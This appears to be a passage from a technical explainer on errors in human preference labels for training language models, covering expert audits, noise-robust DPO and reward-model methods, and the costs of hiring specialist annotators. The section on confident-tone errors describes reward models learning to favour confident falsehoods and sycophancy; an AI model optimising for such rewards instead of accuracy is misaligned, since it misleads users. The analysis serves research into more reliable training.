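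The later scores are hard to interpret because the students saw the same reports up to four times. By the third audit, they knew the subject and its sources better and had a stronger AI checker. No comparison group reviewed the claims again without AI, so we can't tell how much of the 30-point gain came from the checkers. A useful control would be to return some claims for another review without new evidence.

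The sample of people is also small. Each student checked three reports, which suggests that only five students checked the 15 reports in the test set. Huang and colleagues allowed for differences between reports and still found a gain from the second audit to the third, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points. The gain is therefore less likely to be due to a lucky choice of reports, but five students are too few to represent experts as a whole.

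About a month later, the students reviewed the hidden claims again, this time knowing how the researchers had made them, and agreed with 99.3% of the answers. A faulty answer key is therefore unlikely to explain the low initial score. The result also suggests that the students could recognise most of the errors once someone pointed them out.

### Mistakes in other expert datasets

Errors in expert work are not limited to AI-written reports. Huang and colleagues cite annotation mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions for AI systems, and flawed search strategies in published scientific reviews. They also compared DeepFact-Eval's verdicts with the labels in three existing datasets, then had people re-examine cases where the two differed:

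| Dataset | Labels compared | Disagreements | What the re-examination found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, scientific claims checked against abstracts | 188 | 29 | In 12, the evidence didn't support the label. Of the other 17, experts favoured the AI in 4 and the dataset in 6, and couldn't settle 7. |
| ExpertQA, AI answers to questions that experts wrote | 200 | 90 | 14 were not factual claims. Experts re-examined 30 of the other 76 and sided with the AI in 28. |
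| Factcheck-Bench, claims from AI answers | 200 | 36 | The researchers attributed 32 to doubtful labels or unclear claims. |

The ExpertQA result is the most worrying, because the comparison used only claims that annotators had labeled "definitely" correct or incorrect. But the experts who re-examined the claims could use language models, which might make the same mistakes as DeepFact-Eval. As in the audit by Nahum and colleagues, nobody rechecked the claims on which the AI agreed with the original label. The 200 claims were split evenly between the two labels, so the result is not an error rate for the whole dataset.

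The SciFact figures are easier to assess because each label comes with evidence. Huang and colleagues estimate that DeepFact-Eval's true accuracy on SciFact was 94.7%, not 84.6%. They count the AI as correct on the 12 labels with unsuitable evidence, and assume that the unsettled cases would have split the same way as the settled ones. Both steps are generous, since a label can be right even if its evidence is poor.

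Some of these labels go wrong because an annotator turned a narrow finding into a broad one. SciFact marks as true the claim that the gene *CHEK2* is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind the label found no convincing link for common variants, but its data on a rare variant pointed towards a higher risk. An annotator who knew the field but read only the main finding could easily approve the claim.

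Other labels become outdated. SciFact states that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, and the study it cited supported this. Later research with longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. More careful checking would not have helped the original annotator, because the later research did not exist yet. Niwa and colleagues date each factual label, so later users can at least see which ones to check again.

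## What wrong labels do to the trained model

Even a careful expert's label can become outdated, so every dataset contains some errors. The harm depends partly on their number, but more on whether they favour the same kind of answer.

### Random flips

Suppose annotators who knew all the facts would prefer answer A with probability p, and that something unrelated to the answers, such as a misclick, then flips a share e of the labels. A recorded label favours A if it did so originally and nobody flipped it, or if it originally favoured B and was flipped:

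P(label favours A) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

This is the formula from Luo and colleagues when every pair has the same reliability, w = 1 − e. If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, 74% of labels favour A instead of 90%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap then falls from ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05.

As long as the label error rate e is below one half, the order of the answers stays the same, because if error-free labels would favor A with probability p above one half, most of the actual labels will favor A too. But the gaps in reward between answers shrink, and the largest shrink the most. At e = 0.2, no gap can exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, even if A gives the right dosage and B a fatal one, so the reward model separates serious errors from slight ones less clearly.

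A smaller gap also weakens the next stage of training, reinforcement learning. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has strength β, ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/β). With β = 1, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds by 9, while a gap of 1.05 multiplies them by only 2.8. A developer can partly compensate by lowering β.

More data also helps. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses a simplified language model and a loss that corrects for flipped labels. With this loss, training needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs to guarantee the same performance as clean data, where e is the flip rate. This is 1.6 times as many pairs at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. By this estimate, labels with 20% random errors are better value than perfect ones if they cost less than about 36% as much.

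### Errors that follow a confident tone

Now suppose the false answer sounds more confident, and annotators pick the accurate one only 40% of the time. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, so the reward model scores the false answer higher. Collecting more labels makes this outcome more certain:

| Number of labels | Chance that most are right, if each is right 74% of the time | Chance that most are right, if each is right 40% of the time |
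|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 40% |
| 11 | 96% | 25% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% |

A reward model learns from features that many pairs share, so wrong labels on different pairs can add up to a preference for confident errors, even if each pair has only one label.

Suppose annotators compare accurate answers with false ones. In half the pairs the accurate answer sounds more confident, and they choose it 90% of the time. In the other half the false answer sounds more confident, and they choose the accurate one only 40% of the time. Let the reward model give a points for accuracy and c points for confidence. Fitting the labels requires a + c = 2.20 and a − c = −0.41, the log-odds of 90% and 40%, so a is 0.90 and c is 1.30. Although 65% of the labels are correct, the reward model gives more points for confidence than for accuracy. The language model can then raise its reward by sounding confident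 on every question, including those it can't answer accurately.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar point about answers that agree with the user. It analyses the reward that training would reach with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, and finds that a systematic bias in the labels carries over to the reward. Even a small bias has an effect. In an illustration from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), raising the chance of preferring one answer from 50% to 53% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12.

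Reward models can also rely on superficial features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that such features had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences, but −0.12 with people's. The models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Reinforcement learning can then widen the difference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which a slight skew towards longer answers in the preference data became much larger after RLHF.

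### Correcting for a known flip rate

The two simplest repairs change the loss and leave the labels alone. Let L(chosen) be the usual loss for the recorded label, and L(rejected) the loss if the label had gone the other way. Label smoothing uses

(1 − e)·L(chosen) + e·L(rejected)

This gives the rejected answer some weight in every pair. The loss for a single label is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 1 − e, so a wrong label stops widening the gap between the two answers once the model reaches that probability.

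Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the second term instead and rescale the result:

[(1 − e)·L(chosen) − e·L(rejected)] / (1 − 2e)

In the example with random flips, 74% of labels favour A and 26% favour B. The corrected loss gives A a total weight of (0.74 × 0.8 − 0.26 × 0.2) / 0.6, or 0.9, which is the original probability, so on average it equals the loss on unflipped labels. Label smoothing gives A a weight of 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64, which narrows the gap between A and B further than the flips already had.

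Both methods assume that every pair has the same chance of a flip. For the confident-tone errors, the average rate is 35%, since annotators are wrong on 60% of one half and 10% of the other. Here are the reward gaps in favour of the accurate answer if each method gets the correct average rate:

| Training loss | Random flips at 20% | Confident-tone errors, where the false answer sounds more confident |
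|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.05 | −0.41 |
| Label smoothing | 0.59 | −0.12 |
| Corrected for the flip rate | 2.20 | −1.61 |

The correction moves the recorded preference further from 50%, in whichever direction it already leans. This restores the correct gap after random flips, but it makes the reward model's preference for the confident error about four times as strong. Label smoothing weakens the preference for the error but doesn't reverse it.

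Misjudging the error rate causes problems even when errors are random. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 30%, the corrected loss gives A a weight of 110%, and training can keep widening the gap without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the assumed rate by cross-validation, choosing the value that works best on held-out labels. But if the held-out labels contain the same confident-tone errors, a model that learns those errors will score well.

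Luo and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. They flipped 10% to 40% of labels according to a feature unrelated to the true preference, then measured the angle between the learned direction of preference and the true one. The angle was about 34 degrees for DPO both with and without the flip-rate correction, compared with 9 degrees for training on unflipped labels. The correction reduced the overall estimation error from 0.67 to 0.56, but it did so by adjusting the strength of the preference, not its direction.

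### Giving each pair its own flip rate

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) let e vary from pair to pair. They predict it with a logistic regression on the length of the answers, how improbable they are under the language model, and the gap between their implicit rewards. If the estimate for a pair exceeds 50%, the update reverses and favors the rejected answer.

This solves the problem if the estimates are right. If the flip rate is 60% and the accurate answer is always better, the formula gives 0.6 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, which matches the recorded labels. But a developer who doesn't know which answer is false can't tell which pairs have the 60% rate. The features that Xu and colleagues use also ignore the order of the answers. They can show that pairs with very different lengths have more errors, but not that annotators wrongly choose the longer answer. Their method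 starts by training the language model on the uncorrected labels, so the model may have learned the bias before the method estimates the flip rates.

Developers can set the rates more directly with known-answer items. Suppose annotators are right on 90% of these items when the accurate answer sounds more confident and 40% when it doesn't, and both cases are equally common. When an annotator picks the confident answer, the chance that she is right is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. When she picks the cautious answer, it is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. The developer can then give more weight to choices of cautious answers without knowing which answer in each pair is false. This requires reliable ratings of tone and known-answer items with the same mix of errors as the rest.

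Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, correct a large set of cheap labels with a small trusted set. Their cheap labels come from AI judges, but the same algebra applies to crowdworkers. More cheap labels reduce random variation but leave the bias unchanged. Removing the bias entirely introduces variation that only more trusted labels can reduce, so the method accepts some bias when trusted labels are scarce. In the simplest case, the weight on the correction from the trusted labels is

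B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the bias of the cheap labels in each training update, n is the number of trusted labels, and S/n is the random variation those labels leave. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, 100 trusted labels give a weight of 50%, and 1,000 give 91%.

### Filtering and reweighting doubtful pairs

Another approach is to find suspect labels and give them less influence. It works only if wrong labels look different from right ones.

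*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) tested the simplest filter, which removes pairs whose two responses get similar scores from a reference reward model. Filtering helped when labeling errors were concentrated on these close pairs, even though a threshold of 80% confidence removed more than half the pairs. It didn't help when labels were flipped at random, because the flip rate was the same among the remaining pairs. It would also miss a labeler's factual mistake on a pair with clearly different scores.

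Yeh and colleagues used the votes of their eight reward models to guide the automatic cleaning of Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4 then compared answers from Llama-3-8B trained on the cleaned data with answers from the same model trained on the original data. The model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of the comparisons. Because that figure includes ties, it doesn't show how often the cleaned data led to a better answer.

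Pan and colleagues propose a filter called SelectiveRM, based on optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two collections at the lowest total cost:

1. Convert each prompt and its answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together.
2. Set the cost of matching one text's label to the reward model's prediction for another text. The cost is the distance between the texts plus the mismatch between the label and the prediction.
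3. Find the cheapest matches, but leave out part of the dataset. If the developer estimates that 20% of labels are wrong, match only 80%.
4. Train on the matched labels, then repeat with the new predictions.

A low rating for an answer is hard to match if the model predicts high ratings for similar answers, so the filter tends to discard that rating. With 20% of labels flipped, filtering reduced the mean squared error on unflipped test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer and from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback. But the best competing filters achieved most of this reduction, with errors of 0.066 on HelpSteer and 0.108 on UltraFeedback.

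Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may fail when wrong labels show the same consistent patterns as correct ones. This can happen when labelers choose wrong answers because they sound confident. As with Cleanlab, the filter may then reject the labels of the few people who checked the facts.

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, reweights pairs instead of discarding them. It gives full weight to every label that matches the language model's ranking of the pair or conflicts with it only mildly. As the conflict grows, it lowers the label's weight and can eventually reverse the label. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also reweights pairs, after finding that ordinary DPO is vulnerable to flipped labels.

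RW-DPO detects flipped labels much better in simulations than with a real language model. When only clear-cut simulated labels were flipped, it flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. With a language model and random flips, it flagged about 30% of the flips and 11% to 13% of the correct labels, so at least half of its flags were wrong. Since the method relies on the model's own judgment, it also has no basis for flagging a label that rewards a confident error if the model has learned to prefer such answers.

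### Experiments with added noise

Researchers have measured the effect of random errors by deliberately flipping labels and retraining a model. Gao and colleagues trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, with DPO on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model's labels as correct and introduced errors at rates from 5% to 50%. They then measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the answers T5-Large gave before DPO.

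Below a 30% error rate, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The 30-point loss that the paper highlights therefore applies only to very noisy data. Training still improved the model when 45% of labels were wrong, and made it worse only when labels were completely random.

Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise: labels flipped at a fixed rate, errors that are more likely on close calls, and random error in each answer's score. They found that all three did similar harm at the same error rate, and concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. But none of the three was a systematic error, such as favouring a confident tone, so the conclusion doesn't extend to errors of that kind.

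Chowdhury and colleagues tested random flips on an easier task. They trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs to write positive film reviews and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. The average reward was 0.99 for DPO on clean labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, it was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the flip-rate correction. However, the researchers knew the exact flip rate, and judging whether a review is positive doesn't require factual knowledge.

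The most recent experiment, by Luo and colleagues, used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. They flipped labels at random and compared each model with ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. A Skywork reward model judged answers to 2,000 prompts, so 50% means equal performance:

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
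| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Corrected for the flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Ordinary DPO lost only about four points with 10% of labels flipped and eight points with 20%. Label smoothing did worse than no correction, as it did on the film reviews. This fits the derivation, in which smoothing shrinks the gap a second time.

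PLC-DPO, a rival method that blends every label with its opposite, did as well as RW-DPO, and neither performed worse as the flip rate rose. But PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels, and both methods beat ordinary DPO even when no labels were flipped, so their success doesn't show that they found the wrong labels. They may simply have kept the model from fitting any label too closely, or reduced the effect of errors already in UltraFeedback.

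Together, these results are good evidence that training tolerates moderate random noise. Pan and colleagues found the same for reward models, with SelectiveRM's error on HelpSteer rising only from 0.056 to 0.063 as the flip rate went from 5% to 20%. A developer whose labels contain 10% random errors probably doesn't need to relabel the whole dataset.

These experiments measured win rates, sentiment scores or errors in predicting ratings, not factual accuracy. A model could do well on all three while inventing dates. The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who found that training on flawed rewards raised people's approval of answers but barely made the answers more accurate. But their study didn't vary the share of wrong labels, and the rewards had flaws besides annotator error.

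A developer could test directly whether the effect of wrong labels depends on which pairs are mislabeled, using pairs of answers in which one answer has a planted factual error. One copy of the dataset would have 20% of its labels flipped at random. Another would have the same number flipped, but only in pairs where the false answer sounds more confident. After the developer trains a model on each copy, annotators could compare the share of supported claims in the two models' answers.

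## What near-perfect reliability costs

Models can learn from labels with a fair amount of random error, but a developer whose model will answer questions about drug dosages may still want labels that are right 99% of the time. The obvious way to get them is to ask several people to label each item and use the majority answer.

### Buying accuracy with votes

If n annotators judge an item separately and each is right with probability a, the majority is right with probability

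P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · aᵏ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick the k annotators who are right. With three annotators who are each right 80% of the time, this comes to 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%.

| Annotators per item | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 80% of the time, but all wrong together on 3% of items | Each right 40% of the time |
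|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 40% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 89.1% | 35% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 93.1% | 32% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 27% |
| 13 | 99.3% | 96.7% | 23% |

If errors are independent, the first two extra labels raise accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Going from nine labels to 13 adds only 1.3 points, bringing accuracy to 99.3%, and reaching 99.9% takes 21 labels. The developer can save some money by collecting labels one at a time and stopping once an answer has seven votes out of a possible 13, since the remaining votes can't change the result. This gives the same 99.3% accuracy with an average of 8.7 labels per item.

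Using better annotators reduces the number needed much more. Reaching 99% accuracy takes about 130 people who are each 60% accurate, but only five who are 90% accurate or three who are 95% accurate.

The third column shows accuracy when annotators share some errors, perhaps because they all consult the same mistaken Wikipedia article. Accuracy then can't exceed 97%, however many votes are collected. The shared errors can't be detected from the votes either, because the annotators all agree on those items.

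Differences in difficulty between items can do even more damage. Suppose annotators are right 95% of the time on three-quarters of the items, but only 35% of the time on the rest, where the false answer sounds better. Their average accuracy is 80%. Taking the majority of three votes raises it to 81.5%, but 13 votes lower it to 78.2%, and a very large panel would lower it to 75%. So the developer can't predict the accuracy of 13 votes from a score of 80% on known-answer items, and also has to look for items that most annotators got wrong.

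### One answer, thirty claims

Labeling a long answer correctly requires many correct judgments. If annotators are right about 99% of claims and their errors are independent, they label every claim in a 30-claim answer correctly only 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of the time. They label every claim in two such answers correctly 55% of the time.

| Accuracy per claim | 30-claim answers with every claim labelled correctly |
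|---|---|
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |
| 99.97% | 99% |

Getting to the last row by voting would take 27 independent annotators for every claim, if each is right 80% of the time.

Good fact-checkers may already be near the 99% row. Min and colleagues hired freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise and had passed a two-hour test. When two of them checked the same biography, they disagreed on about 9% of claims, and the researchers attributed 21% of those disagreements to plain mistakes. Those mistakes affected about 2% of all claims, or roughly 1% for each fact-checker. The estimate leaves out mistakes they both made, so their true error rate was probably higher.

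A preference label can be correct even when some of the claim labels behind it are wrong, because a mistake matters only if it changes the winner. Suppose two answers have 30 claims each, with three false claims in A and five in B. At 99% accuracy per claim, A still wins about 97% of the time. If B has only four false claims, A wins 79% of the time, the two tie 18% of the time, and B wins 3% of the time. A developer who needs only the winner can therefore spend less on lopsided pairs, but close pairs need almost perfect claim labels.

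### How long checking takes

Published times per claim range from ten seconds to almost half an hour. For a 2023 paper, Min and colleagues paid $15 to $25 an hour and spent $4 per biography, which implies about 10 to 16 minutes of work. Tian and colleagues attribute two more figures to them: nine minutes for a professional to check a well-known person's biography, and about $2,000 for 505 biographies.

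The two prices match, since $2,000 divided by 505 is $3.96. But $3.96 for nine minutes is about $26 an hour, just above the top of the stated pay range. The nine minutes may leave out some of the paid work, such as revising the list of claims, so it is best to treat it as a low estimate.

*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) reports much longer times. Without special software, an annotator took about an hour and a half on a 120-word answer and more than four hours on a 400-word one, especially on unfamiliar subjects. The researchers then built a tool that drafted the claims and fetched about five web passages for each. With it, an answer of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes.

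At the other extreme, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) found in *MUCH* that people could label about 350 claims an hour. The researchers estimated that people would need 100 hours to label the full set, and used AI judges instead for about $50.

| Project | Time per claim | What the annotator starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Dentan and colleagues | 10 seconds | A fragment of a short answer and the right Wikipedia page |
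| Min and colleagues | 16 to 28 seconds | Draft claims, with Wikipedia as the only source |
| *Factcheck-Bench*, with the tool | 2 to 4 minutes | Draft claims and about five web passages for each |
| Niwa and colleagues | 3 minutes | Up to ten approved web pages |
| *Factcheck-Bench*, without the tool | 18 to 24 minutes or more per bullet point | The answer and a search engine |
| Huang and colleagues | 25 minutes, over all rounds | The scientific literature, and in later rounds an AI checker's reasons |

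The amount of text counted as one "claim" varies widely. Dentan and colleagues used a program that starts a new claim at common words and punctuation marks. In the answer "The first Carolingian king was Clovis", an annotator has to reject only the name. The answers in their study averaged 97 characters, so an annotator could finish one in about a minute.

The search for evidence makes a bigger difference. Each question in *MUCH* came with a Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Min and colleagues also limited their annotators to Wikipedia, and had each annotator check three biographies of the same person, one from each model, because this saved time overall. In *Factcheck-Bench*, the passages from the tool settled only two-thirds of the claims. Annotators had to search by hand for evidence on the other 222, many of which were true but concerned specialist or little-known subjects.

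Besides giving verdicts, the annotators for *Factcheck-Bench* rewrote claims so that each made sense alone, judged whether every passage supported each claim, corrected the false ones and put the answer back together. The researchers had also deliberately chosen answers that were likely to be wrong, mostly from a collection in which they kept an answer only if software found support for less than 20% of its claims.

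Length explains some of the difference between nine minutes and four hours. The biographies averaged about 140 words, so the 400-word answers were almost three times as long. But the answers also took about nine times as long per word.

These times are also for one person. *Factcheck-Bench* gave each answer to two annotators, who worked separately and then discussed their differences, and a third person helped with the evidence. Even at 15 to 30 minutes per annotator, that is at least 30 to 60 minutes of paid work per answer, before any discussion.

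### What specialists charge

Most public figures on expert pay come from Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits specialists for AI developers, or from interviews with its chief executive, Brendan Foody. Some are advertised rates, and others are average rates the company says it pays.

Mercor's listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour. Applicants need either a degree and two or three years' experience, or a master's course in progress or recently finished. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives pay ranges for doctors and lawyers. The article is in Swedish and draws on Fast Company's interview with Foody and Mercor's adverts. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertised on 4 December 2026, based on 3,988 open listings of all kinds.

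| Work | Mercor's advertised range | Platform medians, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | $50–60 | – |
| Doctor | $110–250 | $37–180 (includes nursing) |
| Lawyer | $60–150 | $20–141 |

The medians are low partly because of where platforms hire. Headlines tend to feature the highest rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, leads with an advert offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour. A developer who needs ordinary contract law checked would probably pay much less. For doctors, Mercor's *Medical Expert* offers a more typical rate of $130 to $150 an hour for a six-week project.

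Sources give at least four averages for what Mercor pays. Mercor's home page gives $91 an hour, its page for experts gives $111, and, according to Dagens PS, Foody told Fast Company about $125. *"تدريب" الذكاء الاصطناعي و"زرع المعلومات في رأسه"* (2026), an Arabic article in Emarat Al Youm that draws partly on the New York Times, gives about $105. The averages may differ because they come from different months, or because one is taken over contracts and another over hours. Mercor's page for biotech scientists says that most contracts in that field have paid $110 to $125.

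The higher figures are close to what a doctor could earn elsewhere. Mercor's *Physician*, an advert for a survey, puts the expected wage of US physicians at about $127.85 an hour. So $125 an hour is a reasonable budget for a specialist, though a dermatologist or psychiatrist may cost twice as much.

General annotation work pays much less. Mercor's summary of data from three job sites, also reported by Dagens PS, gives average pay of $31 an hour for AI trainers and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. A budget of $20 an hour is therefore possible, but well below what Mercor offers a generalist who can do research.

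Annotators may also earn less than the advertised rate. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert says a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task after she had started, with no pay for tasks that ran over. One account doesn't show how common this is. But if a task takes 15 minutes and the platform pays for only 10, an hourly rate of $125 falls to about $83.

The client pays more than the annotator receives. Sacra, an investment-research firm, estimates that contractors receive 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. On Mercor's first contract, the client paid $500 a week and the engineer received roughly 70% of it, according to Fortune (2025). If those shares still apply, the developer pays $179 to $208 for each hour of work that earns the expert $125.

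### Whether there are enough experts

Foody told Fast Company that AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and higher pay may ease the shortage. But developers were still recruiting in November, when Malone (2026) reported in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that platforms were offering professionals $100 an hour or more.

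Estimates of the number of experts differ enormously. Sacra counts more than 30,000 contractors active each week, while Foody told Fast Company that the network had over 100,000 people. In November 2026, Foody wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more than five million experts in the network were "getting paid to train frontier AI models".

Mercor says it pays out more than $4 million a day, or about $28 million a week. Split among 30,000 people, that is about $930 each a week, or nine hours' work at $105 an hour, which is plausible for a part-time job. Split among five million, it is $5.60 each, so the five million probably includes everyone who has signed up, or at least many people who worked once and left.

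At $105 an hour, $4 million a day buys about 38,000 hours of work, so the network as a whole could check a large dataset very quickly. But finding the right people within it is difficult. A platform may have thousands of available lawyers and nobody who knows the relevant drug interactions. According to Bianet, Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, which suggests that many people want the work but too few pass its screening.

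### A budget for 100,000 pairs

Suppose a developer wants labels for 100,000 preference pairs, or 200,000 answers. The pay is

total pay = pairs × 2 × hours per answer × hourly rate × annotators per pair

At nine minutes an answer, one annotator per pair takes 30,000 hours, which costs $0.6 million at $20 an hour or $3.75 million at $125. Using three experts per pair at $125 an hour raises the cost to $11.25 million. At four hours an answer, one expert per pair takes 800,000 hours and costs $100 million at the same rate.

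| Time per answer | Hours, with one annotator per pair | At $20 an hour | At $50 | At $125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 30,000 | $0.6 million | $1.5 million | $3.75 million |
| 34 minutes | 113,000 | $2.3 million | $5.7 million | $14.1 million |
| 4 hours | 800,000 | $16 million | $40 million | $100 million |

The middle row uses the average answer from Niwa and colleagues, which has 11.3 claims, and allows three minutes per claim. It is probably the best estimate for short answers to questions that need a web search. The first row suits biographies of well-known people, and the last suits long answers on unfamiliar subjects, checked without the help of software.

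Hiring experts at $125 an hour instead of generalists at $20 multiplies the cost by about six, and using three annotators instead of one triples it. Spending four hours on each answer instead of nine minutes multiplies it by about 27, so the developer should measure the time before arguing about the rate. A pilot with 100 pairs would cost $3,750 in expert pay at nine minutes per answer and $100,000 at four hours. Either sum is small compared with the difference between the budgets.

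The second answer in a pair may also take less time to check than the first, because both respond to the same prompt and the annotator can reuse some of her searches. If the second answer takes half as long, the cheapest expert budget falls from $3.75 million to $2.8 million.

### Screening and review

These sums assume that the developer has already hired suitable experts. Suppose it hires doctors on the terms in Mercor's advert, 20 hours a week for six weeks. Each works 120 hours, so the 30,000-hour project needs 250 of them. If one in four candidates passes a two-hour paid test, the developer has to test 1,000.

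| Work | Hours | Pay at $125 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling 100,000 pairs once | 30,000 | $3.75 million |
| Testing 1,000 candidates | 2,000 | $0.25 million |
| One known-answer pair for every ten ordinary pairs | 3,000 | $0.375 million |
| A second expert's fresh check of one pair in ten | 3,000 | $0.375 million |
| Total | 38,000 | $4.75 million |

If experts receive 60% to 70% of what the developer pays, the bill is between $6.8 million and $7.9 million. This excludes the cost of the developer's own staff, who write the instructions, prepare the known-answer items and settle disputes.

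The screening cost depends heavily on the pass rate. If only 2% of candidates passed, the developer would have to test 12,500 people, which would take 25,000 hours in total and cost $3.1 million. This may be why recruiters start with cheaper screening. Mercor gives doctors a 25-minute interview, and gives generalists three minutes with an AI interviewer before a short paid assessment. But a candidate can talk well about medicine in an interview without being good at finding a false claim.

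Proving that each doctor is 99% accurate would cost far more than any of this. A test that allows no mistakes needs 299 known-answer pairs per doctor. At 18 minutes a pair, that would take 90 of the doctor's 120 hours and cost about $11,200 in pay. Testing all 250 doctors would cost $2.8 million.

The fresh check of one pair in ten is also mainly a measurement. If 90% of the original labels are right and the second expert corrects every mistake she sees, the dataset's accuracy rises only to 91%. Getting to 99% means several labels for every pair:

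| Accuracy of each annotator | Labels per pair for at least 99% | Rate | Pay for 100,000 pairs, at 9 minutes an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | About 130 | $20 | $78 million |
| 80% | 13 | $125 | $48.8 million |
| 90% | 5 | $125 | $18.8 million |
| 95% | 3 | $125 | $11.3 million |

Reaching 99% accuracy by majority vote costs the most with cheap annotators, because so many are needed to outvote the mistakes. An annotator who is right 90% of the time is therefore worth 2.6 times the hourly rate of one who is right 80% of the time, if both work at the same speed.

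The table assumes a level of accuracy for each doctor, but nobody has shown that doctors judge 95% of pairs correctly after nine minutes per answer. The specialists in *DeepFact* had more than nine minutes for a single claim and got only 60.8% of the hidden test right on their own, though most of its claims contained planted errors. If careful work takes 34 minutes per answer, every cost in the table is almost four times as large. The costs are also calculated as if experts' errors were independent, so the true accuracy would be lower than 99% wherever experts share a mistake.

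### What more money cannot fix

Higher pay attracts more doctors, but it doesn't increase the number who know a rare disease. In a small field, the available experts may have trained together and read the same textbook, so they are more likely than strangers to make the same errors. Labels from five of them may therefore be little more reliable than labels from two.

Better models also shrink the pool of people who can judge them. According to Dagens PS, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for the data company Surge AI, writes problems he believes no model will solve for two years, and the latest ChatGPT then solves them in half an hour. The only mistakes left in such a model are the hardest ones to find. Demand for a specialty also tends to fall once a model has learned it, Emarat Al Youm reports. A developer who returns a year later for corrections may therefore find that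 the original experts have moved on.

Paying for contractors' time also doesn't guarantee independent judgments, because they may use AI to review AI answers. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software partly to prevent this, and a spokeswoman said in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* that the company had caught some doing it.

Some claims have no clear label, however much a developer spends on annotation. About 6% of the claims in Min and colleagues' study were debatable and split the fact-checkers. A bigger panel would show how opinion divides on those claims, but it couldn't make one verdict correct. In *Factcheck-Bench*, 19 of the 94 answers contained a claim that annotators couldn't settle even after searching by hand. A target of 99% accuracy makes sense only for claims that sources can settle, so the developer should record the others separately.

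Delay is easier to reduce, because the developer can hire more doctors, but only up to a point. At nine minutes an answer, the 250 doctors could check 100,000 pairs in six weeks. Fifty doctors would need 30 weeks. At four hours an answer, all 250 would need 160 weeks, or about three years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model that wrote the answers. Hiring ten times as many doctors would cut this to 16 weeks, but the developer would have to accept weaker candidates or test far more people.

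During a long project, some of the facts change. Suppose 2% of labels go out of date each year. If a three-year project collects labels at a steady pace, the average label is 18 months old at the end, so about 3% of the labels are wrong even if every expert was right at the time. Extra votes don't help, so the only remedy is to check the labels again. If 46% of the 100,000 pairs could go out of date, as in the dataset from Niwa and colleagues, each round of rechecking with one expert per pair would cost $1.7 million, even at nine minutes an answer.

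## Using less expert time

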